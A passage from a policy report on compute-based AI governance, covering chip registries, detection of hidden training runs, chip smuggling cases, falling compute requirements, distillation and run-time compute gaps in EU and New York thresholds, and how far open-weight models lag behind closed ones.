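| Register of chip owners | Proposed, with reports on some exports in force | Indirectly, by showing that chips are missing |
| Chip location checks | In the defence package, not yet law | No, because the bill covers chips abroad |
| Shavit's scheme | Untested as a whole | Yes, on chips that officials know about |
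| Tamper-proof counters on chips | No working prototype | Yes, but not for years |

### What satellites and electricity records show

Officials can look for large sites that nobody has registered. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide, because satellites can photograph the buildings and grid operators can see the demand for power. Infrared images can also detect the heat. A training run of the size calculated above would use about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours a day, some 300 times the figure Ansari gives for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022.

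It is easier to locate a data center than to determine what its computers are doing. A site that draws 45 megawatts could be training a model, answering chatbot users' questions or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying on power data alone would mistake other work for AI training.

Software that also looks at network traffic and at how hard the chips are working does better. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but even that rate produces many false alarms when training is rare. Suppose officials apply the software to 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and it errs 5 percent of the time in each direction. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20, but also flag 49 of the other jobs, so fewer than three flags in ten would be right. Most of the real training runs would be legal. The tests used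 data from users who weren't trying to mislead anyone, and the software's accuracy against people who are is unknown.

Satellite and power data are most useful for listing sites to check against a register. If a 45-megawatt data centre appears on the grid operator's list and its owner has registered no cluster, an inspector can visit the site and ask why.

### Smuggled chips

Export controls offer the best available evidence on whether a state can track chips after the first sale. Smugglers and secretive developers have the same reason to falsify a destination or a buyer's name.

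Some large illegal shipments have apparently reached China. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), a Russian state outlet, reports that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending China servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion. Sputnik is a weak source, and the charges are not convictions. If the figure is right, and each chip cost an assumed $40,000 including its share of the server, the money would have bought about 62,500 chips, nearly enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

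Ansari quotes a more reassuring view from the researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote that most assessments consider diversion "relatively small and insignificant". Both views could be true. A few percent of a market of millions of chips makes little difference to the balance between countries, but it could supply one very large training run. Exposing hidden runs therefore requires much better records than just slowing a rival country down.

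The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, shows how long such inquiries can take. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singapore police visited the company's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether someone sent chips on from Malaysia in breach of the rules. Nvidia's quick response to the government's request supports using suppliers as gatekeepers. But about two years after the first inquiry began, officials in three countries were still trying to find out where the chips had gone.

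Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner want to extend the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. A training run can take three months. An investigation that traces the chips years later might lead to the developer's punishment, but the model would have been in use for most of that time. To stop a run, officials need to notice missing chips or unexplained computing within weeks, and a registry with monthly reports would help with that more than a longer time limit would.

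### Whether large runs will stay visible

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest models be required to get approval before training and again before release. It treats undeclared training as a minor problem, arguing that dangerous models require such large investments that regulators will have only a few to watch. The most capable models of the time cost more than $100 million to train, and the paper projected a cost of $1 billion by 2027. It is more concerned with the risk that a company will finish an approved training run and then use the model without permission, for instance internally. Even so, one of its three urgent recommendations is more research on tracking and detecting computer use, so it doesn't assume that officials can already find a hidden run.

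Ansari is less confident, calling the assumption that developers will go on training in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". He thinks the physical visibility of the largest runs could fade within a decade. Rahman finds through modelling that distributed training could escape thresholds for clusters, though at a higher cost. He recommends chip tracking, whistleblower schemes and other checks to restore much of the lost visibility.

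The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because *Certified Safe* describes how companies trained in 2024 and Ansari is concerned with the years ahead. For now, a developer who trains a frontier model outside large clusters loses efficiency. But a state that designs a register today should expect it to last, which favours recording individual chips as well as clusters. A chip register can show that a chip is unaccounted for wherever its owner has put it, and whistleblowers can report a hidden training run at a site of any size.

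A chip registry relies on a few companies continuing to make the chips. China is investing heavily in its own production, and a chip from a factory outside the system would never enter the registry. Assessments of China's progress range from years behind to close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites modelling in which very strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own chips sooner. A registry that only records sales gives buyers less reason to look elsewhere than a ban does, so it might keep the market concentrated for longer.

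### The cost to privacy and lawful computing

A register limited to the largest users would affect few people, because hardly any customer comes near 7 million chip-hours. The owner of an 8,000-chip cluster is a large organisation that already deals with tax inspectors and planning officials. The information can still be sensitive. A rival could learn from a cluster's size and activity when a company is about to release a model, and a foreign intelligence service would like a list of the country's most valuable data centres. Ansari also reports warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, for example to find out which of their opponents have computing power.

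Combining records from several cloud providers would make monitoring more complete but would also further reduce privacy. European data-protection law may restrict sharing these records, particularly with the United States. Shavit's coded snapshots and the sealed processors of Petrie and colleagues would let inspectors check a claim without seeing the model or its data, but these are the least developed controls. Today's methods mostly require companies to trust the office that receives their records.

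The burden on lawful users depends mainly on the threshold. Rahman describes a proposed international agreement that would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Many university departments and small companies own that much equipment, but few could train anything near the frontier with it. A threshold of 8,000 chips, 500 times higher, would exempt them and still cover a single cluster that could complete 10^26 FLOP in a year.

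The November export rule also burdens lawful buyers. A Brazilian hospital group that wants advanced chips for its own research now needs an American licence, while a US-headquartered company next door can avoid one if its supplier files the monthly reports. Some proposals would let a foreign government switch off the hardware, and countries that import their chips will object to that even more. A registry that only records ownership gives the chip-producing countries less power over everyone else, and they may find it easier to get other governments to join.

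Shavit excludes consumer devices from his scheme because enforcing rules on them would require a government to watch what people do on their own computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. Officials would therefore have to accept that they cannot see some training and most private use of downloaded models, even with every other control in place.

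## Whether compute thresholds catch the models that do harm

Even if every developer who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP registered, people could still do harm with models trained with less computation. Those models improve every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A developer can also make a smaller model more capable by copying abilities from a larger one or by using more computation when the model runs. Developers can also publish the smaller model from a country whose government won't help collect a fine.

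### How the computation needed for an ability falls

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, such as a more efficient model design, that let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by the same factor every year, then

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If training efficiency triples each year, the ability will take 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will reach that level after about 1.3 years. The next table continues down to 10^23 FLOP, which one server with eight H100 chips could complete in a year at 40 percent of its peak speed.

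| Yearly gain | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 | Years until 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The range is this wide because researchers disagree about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. It adds that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

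The estimates depend on how researchers compare models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of ability, finds the first one to reach a given level, and then looks for later models that reached the same level with less computation. It also measures how much ability rises among models that used roughly the same amount of computation. Both methods require knowing how much computation went into each model, which many companies don't publish.

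*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether the gains come steadily with time. It attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and later found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. The 88 percent is on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain were 10,000-fold, these two changes would account for about 3,300-fold and everything else for about threefold.

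Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly a small laboratory can catch up, and progress might slow if companies stopped increasing their computing budgets, which have grown about fourfold a year. That would keep a threshold useful for longer. However, the 88 percent is partly extrapolated and covers a period before reasoning models appeared in 2024.

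A government probably couldn't slow algorithmic progress much by restricting large runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that cuts the cost of training a given ability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or tenfold in about 1.7 years. According to the paper, progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

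### Capable models below the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The table lists some of these scores alongside Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Score | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above New York's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
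| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5, open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points more than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 but used roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. Each score has a margin of error of several points, and the figure for Grok's computation is a rough guess, but those errors are far too small to explain the difference in computation.

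If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, it would also fall below New York's threshold, even though it was among the best models in the world at its release. OpenAI would still have to register if it had trained any other model above 10^26 FLOP. But the Act's transparency reports and incident rules apply only to frontier models, so they wouldn't cover GPT-5.

### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

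In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without anyone repeating the teacher's training.

When a developer trains a model on text written by another model, the teacher, the European Commission's guidelines (2025) require the developer to count the computation the teacher used to write that text if the text isn't public. This includes the computation for answers the developer threw away. The developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the teacher.

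Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write 1 trillion tokens and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6:

- writing the text: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. If the company generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the total would rise to 8.3 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Counting the teacher's own training, about 3.8 × 10^25, would have put the student far above it.

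New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which treated a student model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the compute used to train the student cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this provision.

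The final definition counts later modifications of a model, but a student trained from scratch isn't a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. The company in the example would have escaped the original provision too, because Llama 3.1 405B is below 10^26 FLOP and the student's training would cost less than $400,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

A registered company that distils its own large model remains on the register, although the resulting smaller model may fall outside the rules for frontier models. An unregistered company needs access to someone else's large model. If that model is available only as an online service, its owner can watch for customers who request answers in bulk and close their accounts. But if the model's weights are open, the company can run its own copy unobserved.

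### Computation spent when a model runs

Thresholds count the computation used to train a model, but a user can often get better results by spending more computation afterwards. The model can work on a problem for longer, or many copies can attempt it at once. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of 87 percent. This is most useful when the user can tell cheaply which attempt worked. An attacker can test an attack program by running it, whereas checking a recipe for a biological weapon would take laboratory work for every attempt.

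An attack may take little money. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. At $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 would pay for about 330 hours on an H100, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours.

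New York's original text required developers to test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by running it with "increased computational resources". The New York State Senate's final definitions mention only computation used in training. The EU likewise counts the computation a developer uses to improve a model before deployment. Neither could easily count run-time computation, because the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how much other people will use.

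Attackers who rely on run-time computation must pay for it again with every new problem. An attacker who needs thousands of chips to make a weak model dangerous has to rent them, and the cloud provider could notice, but one who needs only $1,000 worth of computation looks like an ordinary customer.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can use an open-weight model without an account, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models roughly measures how long a new ability stays with companies that regulators can reach. Epoch AI has measured this gap in several ways.

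| Comparison | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip | August 2025 | A year or less |

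The difference between three and four months is too small to show that closed models' lead is growing. The longer lag in cybersecurity comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that either.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, for instance if developers prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't see in advance. It finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the post, because testers often use outside companies to run open models, and a badly configured copy would score too low.

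### Foreign developers and published weights

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and EU law formally applies to them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a foreign company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties there, and making the model available for download counts as offering it.

A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, but the developer of a free and open-source model doesn't unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer also doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, although it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption requires a truly open licence, so a model whose licence bans commercial use, for example, doesn't qualify. If DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 meet these conditions, the EU will have no local representative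 to contact about either, because their estimated training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission could end the exemption for a particular model by designating it as a systemic risk. In any case, providers have until August 2027 to bring any general-purpose model released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

A foreign company has to register in New York only if it meets the same compute and revenue thresholds as an American one. Alibaba easily earns enough, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but well below New York's 10^26. A small Chinese laboratory that passed New York's compute threshold might still earn too little to have to register.

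A regulator has some leverage over a foreign company that runs its model as an online service, even if the company has no local office to inspect. European customers can stop paying, and a court may be able to order a block. These measures do much less once the company has published the weights. The Commission can request a recall and impose a fine, and the company might remove the weights from its website, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. The fine will go unpaid if the company has no assets in Europe and its home government won't help.

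Regulators could then turn to parties within their reach, such as websites that host the file, cloud providers that offer the model, and companies that build products on it. That would keep many ordinary businesses from using the model. New York has even fewer options, because the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no power over such intermediaries and a fine of $1,000 a day means little to a company with no presence in the United States.

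### What Nvidia did about the export limits

American export controls show how quickly a company can design a product around a numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, so it was legal to sell in China.

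The government took about a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test and limited chips' computing power, both in total and relative to their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power but faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, so limits aimed mainly at training had left room for a chip that was good at running models. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again a few months later.

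Replacing one limit with another also doesn't stop a buyer from combining many slower chips. Ansari points out that the controls rely on officials being able to detect this but don't give them a way to do so.

AI developers have similar opportunities. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve that model without becoming its provider, although a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

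Developers also measure their own training runs, and the guidelines accept estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check these figures.

### The defence of thresholds

Supporters can accept all these gaps and still argue that a threshold is the best place to start. Ansari summarises the usual reasons: large amounts of computation are detectable and quantifiable, and suppliers can refuse to provide them. A developer can also estimate its training compute before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

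On this view, a threshold is only a first filter, and regulators need a way to correct misclassifications. In the EU, providers above the threshold can contest their classification, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. New York has no equivalent, so a small but dangerous model stays outside the Act until the legislature amends it. DIGIT can recommend such an amendment in its yearly reports.

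The EU has been slow to revise its threshold, even though the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

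Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. It must keep falling to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, but keep rising to cover only the most advanced models. An EU threshold of 10^26 would exempt GPT-4, which free models now easily surpass, but by Epoch AI's estimate it would also have exempted GPT-5. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long, which is a good reason to combine a high threshold with the power to designate smaller models individually.

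The strongest argument for a high threshold is that new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models. A few large companies then have them for some months before open-weight models catch up. If those companies must test their models and tell the government what they find, others can prepare. This works even though the threshold will miss later models with the same ability, provided that

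lag before open-weight models catch up > time to discover and report the ability + time to prepare for it

The cybersecurity lag is about 6.5 months. If a company needs one month to discover and report a new ability, and software makers and their customers need three months to repair the flaws it exposes, they finish about 2.5 months before the lag ends. With a lag of four months, they would finish just in time. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment would be too late in both cases.

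To judge whether the interval is long enough, officials would need to record, for each dangerous ability, when a registered company's model first showed it, when the government and the affected industries learned of it, and when an open-weight model matched it on tests that its developer hadn't seen. They would also need to know how many vulnerable systems had been repaired by that last date. If nearly all had been repaired, in case after case, the interval would be long enough for that kind of harm. The defence would be seriously weakened if a dangerous ability first appeared in a model below the threshold, or if criminals with open-weight models kept exploiting flaws that registered companies had reported months earlier.

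The Firefox attacks are a different problem, because every security fix reveals a new flaw that attackers can exploit until users install the fix. Even with months of warning, browser makers can't repair a flaw that nobody has found yet. They could use that time to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Evidence of success would be a delay shorter than the time an open-weight model needs to build an attack.
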